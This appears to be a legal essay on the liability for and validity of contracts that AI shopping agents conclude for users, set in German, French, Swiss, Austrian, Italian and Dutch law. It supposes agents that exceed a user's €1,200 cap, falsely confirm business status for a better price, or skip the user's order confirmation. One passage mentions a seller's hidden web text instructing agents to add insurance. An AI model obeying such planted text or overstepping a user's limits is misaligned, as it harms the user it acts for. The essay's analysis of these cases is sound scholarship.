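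Other replies try to avoid new institutions. Linardatos argues that § 179 protects the trust that representatives create by presenting themselves as authorised. In his view, a counterparty who recognises an AI agent trusts only that the system is working properly. Linardatos therefore applies the rules on representation without § 179. Kainer and Förster would make the user liable instead of the agent, but only for reliance damages, because the agent does not knowingly exceed its authority. They would limit liability in this way only if the counterparty could tell that it was dealing with a machine, so a user whose agent orders through an ordinary customer account would not benefit.

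Another reply is that § 179(3) of the BGB exempts representatives with limited capacity from liability unless they acted with the consent of their legal representative. A shop that sells a laptop to a fifteen-year-old who has overspent a parent's money may be left with no claim under § 179 against anybody. The BGB therefore does not require that the other party always have a claim against the representative. But the legislature accepted this gap to protect minors, and software needs no such protection. Müller concedes this but relies on a further reason for the rule, that someone who cannot fully understand a transaction does not inspire the kind of trust that § 179 protects.

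Müller's own solution is stricter on users. He considers a user's refusal to ratify the agent's contract an abuse of rights under § 242 BGB, unless the agent has insurance or assets of its own. In his view, the power to refuse mainly protects principals against representatives who pursue their own interests, and AI agents have no such interests. He also compares users who send a penniless agent and then reject its contracts with people who use a straw man to escape liability.

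Yet Müller also limits the user's liability in these cases to reliance damages, which is hard to reconcile with his first conclusion. If the user may not refuse, there should be a contract, and the seller should be able to demand €1,900. Reliance damages make sense if the contract fails. The argument about self-interest is also too narrow, because § 177 equally protects a principal whose honest assistant misreads a figure. The comparison with a straw man may fit a company that uses agents to sell to consumers, but it seems harsh on a consumer who set a clear limit that the agent ignored. For such a user, reliance damages are more convincing.

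### Evident abuse of authority

If the agent stays within its authority but disobeys its mandate, the user normally has to honour the contract. German lawyers make an exception for abuse of authority. According to Universität Siegen's notes, the counterparty deserves no protection if it knew of the breach or if the breach was objectively evident. For the breach to be evident, there must have been strong grounds for suspicion; it is not enough that the counterparty negligently overlooked it.

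The BGH's *Urteil vom 8. Januar 2019* (2019) applied this rule to a managing director who had agreed to transfer all of a company's assets without the shareholders' required approval. His formal authority covered the deal, but the court held that the other party could not derive contractual rights from the deal if that party knew of the abuse or the abuse must have been obvious to it. This applied even if the deal did not harm the company. In Austria, grossly negligent ignorance of the abuse is enough, according to a 1996 Supreme Court decision in the legal database JUSLINE.

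German lawyers disagree about whether the representative must also know that they are exceeding their instructions. According to Lüdde's *BGB AT 1* (2025), most scholars do not require this knowledge, while the Federal Court of Justice requires it only for authority under commercial law. If users had to prove that an AI agent knowingly disobeyed, they could hardly ever rely on the exception. The prevailing view avoids this difficulty because only what the counterparty knew or could not have missed is relevant.

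A seller would usually notice nothing wrong with an order for one laptop at the listed price. That changes if the agent writes in the shop's chat that its user has set a limit of €1,200 and then agrees to €1,900. The seller should also lose if it has hidden text on its website instructing visiting agents to add insurance. German law has a separate rule on collusion. In the case behind the BGH's *Urteil vom 26. März 2025* (2025), the lower court described collusion as deliberate cooperation between representative and counterparty to the principal's disadvantage. An agent tricked by hidden text is not deliberately cooperating with anyone, so the rule on evident abuse suits this case better.

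### Whose knowledge counts

A contract can fail for abuse because of what the seller knows, and the buyer's knowledge can also matter. Suppose an agent buys a used laptop from a private seller. While comparing offers, it found an older advertisement that mentions the laptop's failing battery, but it did not tell the user. Under § 442 BGB, buyers who know of a defect when they conclude the contract generally have no claim based on that defect.

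Under § 166(1), the representative's knowledge counts. Hacker explains in *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* that the principal's own knowledge matters only if the representative was acting on the principal's instructions (§ 166(2)). If these rules apply to agents by analogy, the user may have no claim over the battery because the agent had processed the old advertisement. Under the exception in § 166(2), a user who has heard about the battery and sends an agent to buy that very machine cannot rely on the agent's ignorance. The more precisely users instruct their agents, the more their own knowledge is likely to count.

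It is less clear what it means for software to know something. Hacker distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can see in the system's output, from implicit knowledge, which exists only in the connections of a neural network. For example, an agent might avoid a seller because of a pattern in its training data that nobody can put into words. In *Digitale Wissensorganisation* (2021), a study of companies that use autonomous systems, Linke would not attribute such implicit knowledge to the company. Konertz and Schönhof deny that these systems have any such knowledge. Linke's position seems right, since users cannot protect themselves with information they cannot read.

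For systems that conclude contracts, Linke applies § 166(1) by analogy. In his view, the system does not need legal capacity for this, and attribution is based on risk rather than fault. He also cites four German judgments in which courts in Hamm, Saarbrücken and Frankfurt attributed information to the operator of a system that had obtained or processed it fully automatically. These judgments could help the laptop user if the agent had copied the price cap into the order's comment field, because the seller might not be able to argue that only the seller's own computer had read the comment.

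### A contrast with the common law

The American scholar Deborah DeMott argues that AI agents are not agents in the common-law sense. Her paper *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, which Mik (2026) reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, describes such software as an instrument that its developer creates and its user deploys. For DeMott, legal agency requires a consensual relationship between two persons, in which the agent owes duties of loyalty and can be liable for losses. She nevertheless thinks that apparent authority could help third parties who cannot see an AI agent's instructions. Mik doubts this, because customers may not see the software as separate from the company that uses it, and because the doctrine is unnecessary if the software is only a tool. Mik is also wary of treating users as knowing everything stored in a neural network. Kolt (2026), by contrast, uses agency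 law to identify problems with AI agents, including discretionary authority and loyalty, but warns that its usual remedies may not work for systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed. A German court could reach a result similar to DeMott's by treating an AI agent's order as the user's own declaration, but the user could then no longer argue that the agent had exceeded its authority.

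### Three laptop orders under the rules on representation

The gaming laptop for €1,150 probably binds the user. The agent had authority to buy a laptop for up to €1,200, and the words "for work" are best read as guidance on which one to choose. Whether a machine is suitable for work is a matter of judgement, so a court is unlikely to make the agent's authority depend on it. If the user had written "no gaming laptops", it would be easier to argue that the authority did not cover this purchase.

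If the purchase costs €1,900, the outcome depends on how a court classifies the cap. Because the cap is a fixed figure, it works better as a limit on authority than the words "for work". The user's position is strongest if they gave the agent access to the account only for this errand and stated the cap at the same time. The contract would then be provisionally ineffective, and a user who refused to ratify it would owe the seller at most reliance damages, unless the court followed Müller and treated the refusal as an abuse of rights. The user's position is weaker if the agent has had general access to the account for months. A court might then treat the cap as part of the mandate rather than as a limit on authority, and the user would have to pay the €1,900 unless the seller knew of the cap or could not have missed it.

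As under Robers's rules on blanks, the user can probably keep the laptop and refuse the €15-a-month insurance, even if the agent had broad authority to buy laptops. The insurer could object that buyers often take out such cover with a new device, but the user authorised a purchase with a fixed maximum price, not a monthly payment with no stated end. The user should still object promptly, since knowingly letting the payments continue may amount to ratification.

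## Mistakes: when the user can undo the agent's contract

A user whose agent exceeded its authority can refuse the contract without showing a mistake. The rules on mistake matter when the contract already binds the user, for instance when a court treats the order as the user's own declaration, or treats the €1,200 cap as part of the mandate only. The user may then be able to avoid the contract (*Anfechtung*), unless the court applies the 1963 rule on misused blanks. But German law allows avoidance only for certain kinds of mistake, and its drafters had human mistakes in mind.

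### Which mistakes count

Under § 119(1) BGB, people can avoid a declaration if they did not want to make one with that content, or if they misunderstood what it meant. Justiz NRW (2010) gives the example of a customer who wants a yellow alarm clock but accidentally points at a red one. This is a mistake in declaring (*Erklärungsirrtum*). Slips of the pen or tongue also count, because the person has used a sign they did not want to use (Jura Online, *Erklärungs- und Inhaltsirrtum, Anfechtbarkeit wegen falscher Übermittlung, §§ 119 I, 120 BGB*). In a mistake as to content (*Inhaltsirrtum*), the person uses the intended sign but misunderstands it, like a buyer who orders a gross of eggs thinking a gross is a dozen.

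Under § 120, if a messenger or a technical device changes a message on its way, the sender can also avoid it, as if they had mistyped it themselves.

A mistake about the reasons for a transaction (*Motivirrtum*) normally does not allow a party to undo the contract. A customer who buys a new alarm clock and then finds that the old one works with fresh batteries has to keep the new one. The seller could not have known about the old clock, and sellers could not rely on their sales if buyers could cancel whenever their reasons turned out to be wrong. The law makes exceptions for mistakes about essential characteristics of the goods or the other party (§ 119(2)) and for deceit and threats (§ 123).

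The mistaken party must give notice of avoidance without undue delay after discovering the mistake. According to bevh, the German e-commerce association, courts have settled on an upper limit of about 14 days, though the appeal court in Hamm gave one large online retailer only four. The notice need not contain the word "avoid". In a Düsseldorf case that TU Darmstadt uses for teaching, a court accepted as notice a seller's message "cancelling" an order because of a "system error". Avoidance removes the contract retroactively, and the buyer can reclaim the price. According to Universität des Saarlandes' *Bürgerliches Vermögensrecht*, if the facts are in dispute, the party who wants to escape the contract must prove the mistake.

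### Errors in data, programs and input

Köhler identified three sources of error in computer declarations. Müller adapts them to AI agents.

The first is wrong data. If an insurer's computer has the wrong age for a driver, it will print the wrong premium for that driver, but the correct one for the age it was given. The mistake is in the data rather than in the act of declaring, so it resembles a mistake of motive, and the insurer cannot avoid the contract. The same would apply if an agent bought the €1,900 laptop because an outdated review said that no cheaper machine could run the user's software. The user could avoid the contract only if the seller had deliberately given the agent false information.

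A faulty program is generally no ground for avoidance either, because Köhler treats its result as a mistake in calculation. The Federal Court of Justice took a similar position in BGHZ 139, 177. Rüfner's *Einführung in das Zivilrecht I (27)* gives students a version of the case. A company bids for a public contract, then tells the building authority that a computer error left out the costs of transport and assembly. It asks the authority to disregard the bid, but the authority awards it the contract anyway, at €150,000. The company cannot avoid its bid, even though the authority knew about the mistake. The court did leave room for a defence of bad faith in extreme cases. Menke suggests that the position may be different if the declaration itself states the basis of the calculation.

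Input errors are the mistakes most likely to allow avoidance, but only if the entry leads directly to the declaration. A customer who types the wrong article number into an order form can avoid the order. An employee's typing error in a database from which a program later calculates prices is only a mistake in preparation, which Köhler again treats as a mistake of motive. Köhler finds no declaration if somebody starts the machine by accident, only possible liability for damages. Müller reaches a different result for agents because he regards starting one as a grant of authority. In his view, the agent's contract is valid at first, but the user can avoid the authority and pay reliance damages.

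Müller also argues that a user's mistakes in setting the agent's parameters do not count. Suppose the user types "at most €12,000" instead of "at most €1,200", and the agent spends €1,900. On Müller's view, the user cannot avoid the contract. Yet a similar mistake counts when a person types it into a website. ECC Poland's *Bidding of a virtual game character* describes a Polish buyer who entered a maximum bid of 100,000 instead of 10,000 at an online auction. The German company running the auction eventually accepted that he could withdraw the bid because of a "declaration error".

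It seems arbitrary to treat the two buyers differently just because one typed the extra zero into a message to an agent. There is also a doctrinal argument against it. Ackermann (2013) reports that the prevailing view, with some qualifications, lets principals rely on mistakes in the instructions they gave a human representative. Such an instruction shapes the content of the eventual declaration, so it is more than a motive. That reasoning also fits a price limit typed into an agent.

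### The notebook sold for €245

The leading case on software errors is the Federal Court of Justice's judgment of 26 January 2005 (VIII ZR 79/04). An employee of an online retailer entered a price of €2,650 for a laptop in the company's inventory system. Software copied the entry to the website's product database, but an error in the transfer caused the website to show €245. A customer ordered the laptop at that price. The retailer's system sent an automatic confirmation of receipt, then an email saying that the dispatch department was processing the order. A few days later, the customer received the laptop with an invoice for €245.

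The court found that a contract had arisen at €245. The website was only an invitation, the customer's order was the offer, and the second email was the acceptance. However, it allowed the retailer to avoid the contract, in two steps:

1. The retailer had made a mistake in declaring when it displayed the price. Its employee had typed the right figure, but § 120 suggests that it makes no difference whether a person mistypes a price or faulty software changes it.
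2. This mistake continued to have an effect when the system accepted the order, so it also affected the retailer's acceptance.

The judgment is compatible with Köhler's view of faulty programs. In the notebook case, a person had already decided on €2,650 and the software garbled that decision. In BGHZ 139, 177, the bidder's software produced the price itself, so there was no earlier figure to compare it with. The bidding program that offers €26 because of a bug is closer to the notebook case, since its user can show a complete list of bids that does not include the €26 bid.

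Ackermann agrees with the result but finds the second step imprecise. The acceptance email did not mention a price, so it contained no wrong figure. Someone who sent it with €2,650 in mind would have been mistaken about its content, but nobody did. Whoever ran the automatic sales system probably knew that they did not know the price. In his view, the court attributed the pricing employee's mistake to the company without noticing.

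Ackermann defends this attribution with a principle of neutrality. People who divide the work of making declarations among several helpers should have the same rights of avoidance as people who do everything themselves. A helper's mistake should therefore count if nobody later in the process could still make a relevant mistake on the same point. But the company should bear any additional risks its own organisation creates, because its customers cannot influence them.

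He contrasts the notebook with a case from 30 June 2009 about warrants on gold. The terms gave a ratio of 1.0 instead of 0.1, which multiplied the issuer's obligations by ten. The issuer's employee had forgotten to enter a ratio, and staff at another firm had filled in the one used for silver. The Federal Court of Justice refused avoidance because the employee who forgot the ratio had not been mistaken about it, and the other staff had typed the ratio they meant to type, though for a bad reason.

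### When an agent pursues its goal badly

An agent can pay €1,900 for a laptop for different reasons. It might misread the price as €1,190, lose track of the cap during a long search, or consider the cap but give more weight to finding a laptop suitable for work.

If a human assistant had placed the order, only misreading the price would clearly allow the user to avoid the contract, because the assistant would have been mistaken about the content of the order. An assistant who forgot the cap would be like the employee who forgot the ratio, and one who thought the better machine was worth the money would have chosen it deliberately.

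Müller is stricter and treats even an agent's misreading of its input as irrelevant. The user would have to show that the agent's action was an unwanted mishap comparable to a typing error. This is hard to reconcile with his own premise that the agent's functional understanding of the declaration should take the place of a representative's state of mind. An agent that processes €1,900 as €1,190 has misunderstood the declaration in this functional sense.

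Under Kollmann's approach, as Müller reports it, the user forms an abstract will when setting the agent's parameters and can avoid a contract if the agent implements that will defectively, whatever happened inside the agent. The user could avoid the €1,900 purchase in all three situations by comparing the instruction with the order. This helps users in practice, because they have to prove their mistake and can rarely prove why a neural network made a particular choice. Ismayilzada (2024) takes a more demanding approach in *A Framework for AI-Made Mistakes in German and English Contract Law*. He compares errors in human and AI decision-making and gives techniques for explaining AI decisions a role in the legal test. He notes that the few existing discussions of such mistakes mostly concern automated rather than autonomous systems.

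Müller's main objection to Kollmann is that, under § 166(1), the representative's state of mind is what counts. If a human assistant has authority to spend €2,000 and deliberately ignores an instruction to stop at €1,200, the employer cannot avoid the purchase, because the assistant made no mistake. Kollmann's view would therefore give people who use software a right that employers lack.

§ 166(1) may not apply directly, because Kollmann treats the order as the user's own declaration, but the policy behind it still applies, since people who let somebody else settle the content of a contract cannot easily object that they had something different in mind. A better reply to the argument from § 166(1) is that an employer may have a claim against a disobedient assistant, while the user has none against the agent. Kleiner rejects both positions and would not apply the rules on mistake to agents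 at all, because he thinks a mistake presupposes a human will.

Müller worries that users would keep the good deals and cancel the bad ones, which he calls *Rosinenpickerei* (cherry-picking). His worry applies to Kollmann's view too. The danger is greatest when prices move, because a trader who could cancel a purchase after seeing the price fall would bear none of the market risk. According to Müller, this is one reason securities exchanges usually exclude avoidance or regulate it specially.

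The ordinary rules already prevent some of this. The user needs a ground for avoidance, must act quickly and must usually compensate the other side. Under the prevailing view, a party also cannot use a mistake to escape a contract they merely regret, so the user would have to take the laptop if the seller agreed to sell it for €1,200. A party can lose the chance to back out through its own conduct. heise online's *Price error* reports that the appeal court in Frankfurt ordered a retailer to deliver smartphones at €92 each because the retailer had already sent the buyer the free headphones that came with them. The usual price was €1,099, according to MTR Legal's *Smartphones at rock-bottom prices*.

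These safeguards work well when the user sets a fixed limit, such as €1,200, and the agent places an order for €1,900, because the user did not invent the limit afterwards as an excuse. They work badly when the instruction is to "find good investments", because every loss then looks like evidence that the agent failed to carry out the user's will correctly. Kollmann's view is therefore most convincing when the order breaks a limit that anyone can check. Even then, it departs from the usual rules of representation, and a court might well reject it.

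Ackermann explains that some European model rules (the Principles of European Contract Law, the Draft Common Frame of Reference and a proposed common sales law) do not distinguish between mistakes in declaring and mistakes of motive. Any fundamental mistake can count, but only if the counterparty knew or had reason to know how important the point was, and either shared the mistake or bears some responsibility for it. The laptop's seller neither shared the mistake nor bore any responsibility for it, so the user could not avoid the contract under these rules. More recent model rules on automated contracts contain a separate rule on unexpected actions, which also takes account of what the counterparty knew.

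### The seller's damages

A user who avoids the contract for the €1,900 laptop must return it and gets the price back. Under § 122 BGB, the user must also pay the seller reliance damages. These are usually lower than expectation damages, which would put the seller in the same position as if the user had performed.

Rüfner's *Einführung in das Zivilrecht I (25)* illustrates this kind of loss with a buyer who orders 720 eggs by a slip of the tongue but wants only 360. The seller has to take the other 360 home, where they spoil. The laptop won't spoil as eggs do, but its seller has also spent money because of the order.

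Suppose the seller bought the laptop for €1,600, spent €40 on shipping it, and would have made a profit of €260 on the sale. If the laptop comes back in new condition and is still worth €1,600, the seller has lost only the €40, so its reliance damages are €40. Expectation damages would be €300, the shipping costs plus the lost profit.

The difference is smaller if the seller turned away another customer because it thought it had sold the laptop. The figures below are based on the same €40 shipping cost for that customer and exclude the cost of returning the laptop.

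| What happened | Reliance damages | Expectation damages |
|---|---:|---:|
| The laptop comes back as new, worth €1,600 | €40 | €300 |
| The laptop comes back opened, worth €1,500 | €140 | €400 |
| The seller turned away a buyer at €1,850; the laptop comes back as new | €250 | €300 |
| The seller turned away a buyer at €2,000; the laptop comes back as new | €300 | €300 |

In the last row, the seller's reliance loss is actually €400, because it spent €40 and gave up the €360 it would have made from the other buyer. But § 122 caps reliance damages at the value of the seller's interest in the contract, so avoidance never costs the user more than expectation damages would. The seller gets nothing under § 122 if it knew or should have known of the mistake, for example because the agent had written the price cap in the order's comment field.

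Avoiding the contract usually costs the user much less than performing it. A user who avoids it returns the laptop and pays €40, while one who keeps the laptop spends €700 more than planned.

### The consumer's right of withdrawal

Consumers can often undo an agent's purchase without proving a mistake. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who buys goods from a business at a distance, such as on a website, can generally withdraw within 14 days of receiving them. The consumer need not give a reason, so the right applies whether the agent misread the price, forgot the spending cap or simply chose badly.

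Withdrawal also usually costs the consumer less than avoidance. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, and cannot claim reliance damages for the €40 it spent on shipping. The consumer normally pays to send the laptop back and must compensate the seller for any loss in value if they did more than inspect and test it. If the seller did not properly inform the consumer of the right to withdraw, the withdrawal period can last up to 12 months longer. German insurance law provides a similar right, which usually lets the user cancel the unwanted €15-a-month policy.

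The exceptions cover several things that people are likely to ask agents to buy:

- travel tickets, and hotel rooms, rental cars and event tickets for particular dates
- goods made to the customer's specifications, and goods that spoil quickly
- sealed software, once the consumer has opened it
- downloads, once they have begun with the consumer's consent and acknowledgement that the right will end

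If an agent books the wrong hotel, its user may therefore be able to undo the contract only under the rules on mistake, unless the hotel offers free cancellation. A buyer can sometimes return a specially configured laptop. In 2003 the Federal Court of Justice allowed a buyer to return a notebook assembled to order from standard parts, because the seller could take it apart at little cost.

The right protects only consumers who buy from businesses, so it does not help a company whose agent orders forty laptops, or anyone who buys a used laptop from a private seller. The words "for work" in the laptop instruction also matter, because under § 13 BGB an employee who buys a laptop for their job is still a consumer, but a freelancer who buys one mainly for their business is not.

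An agent might also put the user's right to withdraw at risk by how it fills in a form. According to Boehmert & Boehmert's *BGH on Internet test purchases* (2018), the Federal Court of Justice has allowed business-only shops to rely on a simple confirmation that the customer is a business. If an agent confirms this to get a better price, the seller will argue that the user cannot withdraw.

Business buyers also have less protection before the order goes out. Under § 312i BGB, online sellers must let customers find and correct input errors before they order. Menke explains that in practice this usually means a page that repeats the order and asks the customer to confirm it, but businesses can agree to waive this protection. The page is of limited use if the agent confirms the order without showing the page to the user. If the agent confirms a clearly displayed price of €1,900, it is also harder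 to argue that the price was a slip.

### A gaming laptop bought for work

The gaming laptop for €1,150 is the hardest purchase to undo under the rules on mistake. The agent ordered the machine it had picked, the price was within the cap, and the order reached the seller unchanged. The user objects that the laptop does not suit the purpose it was bought for, which is normally a matter of motive. Kollmann's view might help the user if "for work" counts as a parameter, but a gaming laptop can run office software, so it is hard to show that the agent failed to carry out the instruction rather than carried it out badly.

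§ 119(2) might apply if the agent was wrong about an essential characteristic of the laptop, for instance because it misread the specifications and recorded the wrong operating system. It would not apply if the agent processed the specifications correctly and still rated the laptop as suitable. If the agent had told the seller that the laptop had to run a particular accounting program, and the seller had agreed, the user could rely on a buyer's ordinary rights when goods do not meet the contract. The user would have no such claim if the order named only the model.

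An employee who bought the laptop from an online shop can still send it back within 14 days. A freelancer or a company will usually have to keep it or resell it, unless the shop accepts returns voluntarily.

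## How specific a mandate must be under the civil codes

A user who cannot undo a contract may still argue that the agent never had the power to conclude it. Whether the agent had that power depends on the scope of the user's instruction, and many instructions are vague, such as a consumer's "handle my shopping" or a company's "run my procurement". The civil codes have long had rules for vague powers, because people have long left their affairs to relatives, employees and lawyers. Most of the codes discussed here limit a vague grant to routine business, while German law leaves most of the risk with the person who grants the power.

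### General and special mandates

French lawyers use the word *mandat* for the whole contract with the agent, which usually also confers authority. Under article 1987 of the French Civil Code of 1804, a mandate is special if it covers only one or several matters, and general if it covers all the principal's affairs (reproduced in Criminocorpus, *Le Code civil*, 2023).

Under article 1988, a mandate worded in general terms covers only acts of administration, and the agent needs an express mandate to sell or mortgage property or carry out any other act of ownership. "Look after my car" is therefore a special mandate in general terms, which might cover a repair but not a sale. Under article 1989, the agent may do nothing beyond the mandate, so a power to settle a dispute does not include the power to submit it to arbitration.

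A 2016 reform added similar rules for all representatives. *Les incidences « sur mesure » de l'ordonnance n° 2016-131*, an article on the reform, concludes that these rules mostly codified existing law. Article 1155 limits an authority defined in general terms to "acts of conservation or management" (translation by Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker, *The Law of Contract, the General Regime of Obligations*). A specifically defined authority covers the acts it names and any accessory acts. Lawmakers have had to make an express exception for a general mandate to reach further, as in *Article 490 of the French Civil Code*, which concerns people who plan for their own incapacity.

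French law has no list that sorts ordinary adults' everyday dealings into administration and disposal. The nearest guide is a list for guardians, DREETS Occitanie's *Liste des actes regardés comme actes d'administration ou comme actes de disposition*, which counts maintenance repairs and leases of up to nine years as administration. Under the decree behind the list, Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret n° 2008-1484 relatif aux actes de gestion du patrimoine* (2008), some acts that normally count as disposals may not if they have little effect on the protected person's property or way of life. By that standard, buying a €1,150 laptop is administration for most people. A court could apply these rules to an AI agent only by analogy, since they exist to protect people under guardianship.

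### What a broad grant covers elsewhere

Italian law is similar to French law on this point. Under article 1708 of the Italian Civil Code, a general mandate does not cover acts beyond ordinary administration unless it expressly names them. Any mandate also covers the acts needed to carry it out.

Under the Dutch Civil Code (*Burgerlijk Wetboek* or BW), the scope of an authority depends more on its purpose. Article 3:62 provides that an authority over all the principal's affairs covers disposals only if the principal states this unambiguously and in writing. A narrower authority in general terms also covers them only if the principal states this unambiguously, though not necessarily in writing. However, an authority for a particular purpose covers every act of management or disposal that may be useful for achieving that purpose. A Dutch user who tells an agent to "replace my old laptop as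 cheaply as possible" may therefore have allowed it to sell the old one.

Under article 396 of the Swiss Code of Obligations (*Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*, 1911, droit-bilingue.ch edition), the nature of the business determines the scope of a mandate if the parties have not defined it. But the agent needs special authority to settle a dispute, agree to arbitration, take on liability under a bill of exchange, sell or mortgage land, or make a gift. Selling a valuable painting is not one of these exceptions, so the agent's authority to sell one depends on what its job was.

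The Austrian Civil Code (ABGB) is the strictest of the five. It distinguishes general from special authority in § 1006, and unrestricted from restricted freedom to act in § 1007. Under *§ 1008 ABGB* (JUSLINE), an agent needs an authority that names the type of transaction for purchases, sales, loans, collecting money, lawsuits and settlements. For gifts, partnership agreements and giving up rights without payment, the agent needs an authority for the individual transaction.

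The scope of this last requirement is disputed, because the final sentence of § 1008 accepts a general authority if it names the type of transaction. Universität Graz's *§§ 1002-1034* (2022), an annotated proposal for modernising the code's language, suggests that this sentence is misplaced and should not apply to gifts and similar acts. Austria's Supreme Court nevertheless accepted a type-specific authority for such acts in OGH (2018), at least in powers of attorney that people make in case they lose capacity. In a land-register case, OGH (1996), the court said that an authority for a specific transaction must name its object, the other party and any price. An AI agent's authority could hardly ever meet that standard, because users employ agents to find the seller and the price.

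For ordinary purchases, § 1008 is easier to satisfy than it seems. According to OGH (1978), its purpose is to stop principals from putting themselves entirely at an agent's mercy, but they need not spell out what is obvious in the circumstances. They can also grant the authority orally or by conduct, so a spoken "buy me a laptop" is enough. The person acting for them may also use any means the task necessarily involves (§ 1009).

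The BGB has no comparable list. A general authority to do everything is valid, and the principal can usually grant it without formality. A German court might still read "look after my affairs" as excluding the sale of a house, but through interpretation rather than a statutory presumption. If the authority is broad, the principal bears the risk that the representative uses it badly, except in cases of evident abuse.

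German commercial law is closer to the other codes. Under § 54 of the Commercial Code (HGB), a person with authority to run part of a business can conclude its usual transactions but needs special authority to sell or mortgage land, sign bills of exchange, borrow money or conduct lawsuits. Other limits on the person's authority bind third parties only if they knew or should have known of them. The same rule might apply by analogy to a company whose AI agent runs its procurement. Müller's proposal to give agents authority for all transactions of a certain kind would have much the same effect.

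### When a seller may rely on apparent power

An agent that lacks power may still appear to have it. Under the codes, what the principal has said or done matters more than what the agent claims. OGH (1981) concerned a limited authority for a single matter. The court held that anyone who simply takes a supposed representative's word deals with them at their own risk. It distinguished this from a case in which the principal openly grants unlimited authority but restricts it privately.

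This rule is hard to apply to software. Suppose an agent writes to a seller, "I am authorised to spend up to €2,000." If the agent is like a representative, this statement proves nothing about its authority. If it is only the user's tool, the statement is arguably the user's own, and the seller can rely on it.

Under article 1156 of the French code, a contract beyond the representative's authority does not bind the principal unless the third party legitimately believed the representative had that authority, notably because of the principal's behaviour or statements. A third party who did not know the representative lacked authority may have the contract annulled. Article 1157 protects the principal against an abuse of authority that the third party knew of or could not have missed.

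Article 1158 of the French Civil Code also allows a seller who doubts a contractual representative's authority to write to the principal and ask for confirmation within a reasonable time. If the request includes the required warning and the principal does not reply in time, the representative counts as authorised. This could be dangerous for users who let an agent manage their email, since the agent might overlook the request or answer it itself.

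Swiss law gives particular weight to what the seller was told. Under article 33(3) of the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code* (1911), if the principal informs a third party of the authority, the wording of that message determines the authority's scope. A principal who later restricts or revokes the authority must announce the change too, or a third party in good faith can ignore it (article 34(3)). If a user registers an agent with a shop as able to "place orders on my behalf", a €1,200 cap the user later types into the agent's chat window does not affect the shop. Limits that the seller can see avoid this problem, and Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, suggests that the EU's planned digital identity wallets could show sellers how much an agent may spend.

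In Austria, a person can also declare their will tacitly under § 863 ABGB, through conduct that leaves no reasonable doubt about its meaning. A user who repeatedly pays for an agent's orders may therefore have authorised similar ones.

The Italian code has no general article on apparent authority. A representative's contract binds the principal if it stays within the powers granted (article 1388). Otherwise, the representative must compensate a third party who relied on the contract without fault (article 1398). An agent who exceeds a mandate bears the consequences unless the principal ratifies (article 1711). Italian courts developed a separate doctrine of apparent authority, which generally requires a blameless third party and some fault by the principal. Articles 38 and 39 of the Swiss code likewise require ratification and otherwise allow a claim against the person who acted. Such a claim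 is worthless against an AI agent, as is a claim under § 179 BGB.

Dutch law protects sellers more. Under Article 3:61 BW, a principal cannot deny that the authority existed if the principal's own statements or conduct gave the third party reasonable grounds to assume it did. In *ING/Bera* (2010), the Dutch Supreme Court extended this protection to cases where the appearance of authority arises from circumstances within the principal's sphere of risk. It later clarified that the unauthorised person's own words and conduct are not enough. Dutch courts already apply a limited version of the risk principle that German scholars have proposed for AI agents.

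### Swiss and Austrian views on declarations by agents

All these rules assume there is a representative. In *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für das Obligationenrecht* (2018), the Swiss lawyers Wenger and Oehri doubt that an AI agent can be one. They draw heavily on work by Michael Kianicka. Like Müller, Kianicka accepts declarations made under fixed parameters as the user's own but does not think that the user's general will covers an agent's choices.

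Wenger and Oehri also reject the rules on representation, because software has neither legal personality nor the capacity to judge. They add that agents often do not reveal that they are acting for somebody else. This second objection is weaker for ordinary online shopping, since article 32(2) lets the contract take effect for the principal if the seller did not care who the buyer was.

Under Kianicka's own solution, which resembles Wiebe's, users who create the appearance of a declaration by using an agent are liable for it, and the seller can demand performance. Wenger and Oehri find this elegant but think a doctrine of liability is hardly suitable as the normal basis for contracts, especially because the Swiss Federal Supreme Court does not consistently award performance in such cases. They prefer legislation. Kianicka's solution would also deprive users of most of the protection in article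 396, because a seller who sees only an order cannot know that the mandate behind it was vague.

*Rechtsfähigkeit von KI* (Hanzl and Reinisch 2021) denies that current AI systems have legal personality and reports Zöchling-Jud's view that Austrian law should not grant it to them. But an agent need not be a person for § 1008 to apply by analogy. The provision protects people who hand over too much power, and this protection is useful whether they give that power to a person or a program.

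Rida treats the agent as a technical means without a will of its own, but still applies the usual European rules on authority. Under those rules, if the agent exceeds clear instructions, the contract does not bind the user unless there was apparent authority.

### "Handle my shopping" and "run my procurement"

The reasons for limiting vague mandates apply to AI agents at least as strongly as to people. A human assistant who receives a vague instruction will often ask before doing something unusual, and usually has some money or a job to lose. An AI agent may go ahead without asking. Article 397 of the Swiss code (droit-bilingue.ch edition) allows an agent to depart from instructions only if circumstances prevent it from obtaining permission and it can safely assume that the principal would have agreed. Article 1711 of the Italian code is similar. An AI agent that can message its user in seconds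 will seldom meet the first condition.

The table below shows how the five codes would probably treat an instruction to "manage my affairs" that names no type of transaction. It covers only the scope of the authority and assumes there is no apparent authority.

| Transaction | France | Switzerland | Austria | Italy | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a laptop | Covered | Covered | User must name purchases | Covered | Covered |
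| Selling the user's car | Express power needed | Depends on the task | User must name sales | Express power probably needed | Express written power needed |
| Settling a lawsuit | Express power needed | Special power needed | User must name settlements | Express power probably needed | Express power probably needed |
| Guaranteeing a friend's loan | Express power needed | Special power in the form of a guarantee | Type probably needs naming | Express power needed | Express power probably needed |

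"Handle my shopping" is narrower than "manage my affairs" and clearly refers to purchases, so it should satisfy even § 1008. It would not allow the agent to sell the user's old furniture to pay for new furniture. It also would not normally cover a settlement with a shop that delivered a broken chair, although accepting the shop's standard refund seems to be part of ordinary shopping.

A procurement agent needs somewhat wider powers, including the power to place repeat orders and agree delivery dates. For a trader, selling surplus stock may also be routine. But the agent should have express power before it accepts a supplier's offer to pay 60% of a late-delivery claim in full settlement, or guarantees a subsidiary's debts at a supplier's request. Guarantees may also have to meet formal requirements, as under § 766 BGB. In Switzerland, an authority to give a guarantee must have the same form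 as the guarantee. Austrian law is more flexible about security over property. According to Hartlieb (2023), *Gattungsvollmacht für Drittpfandbestellung ausreichend*, an authority that names the type of transaction is enough to pledge property for another person's debt.

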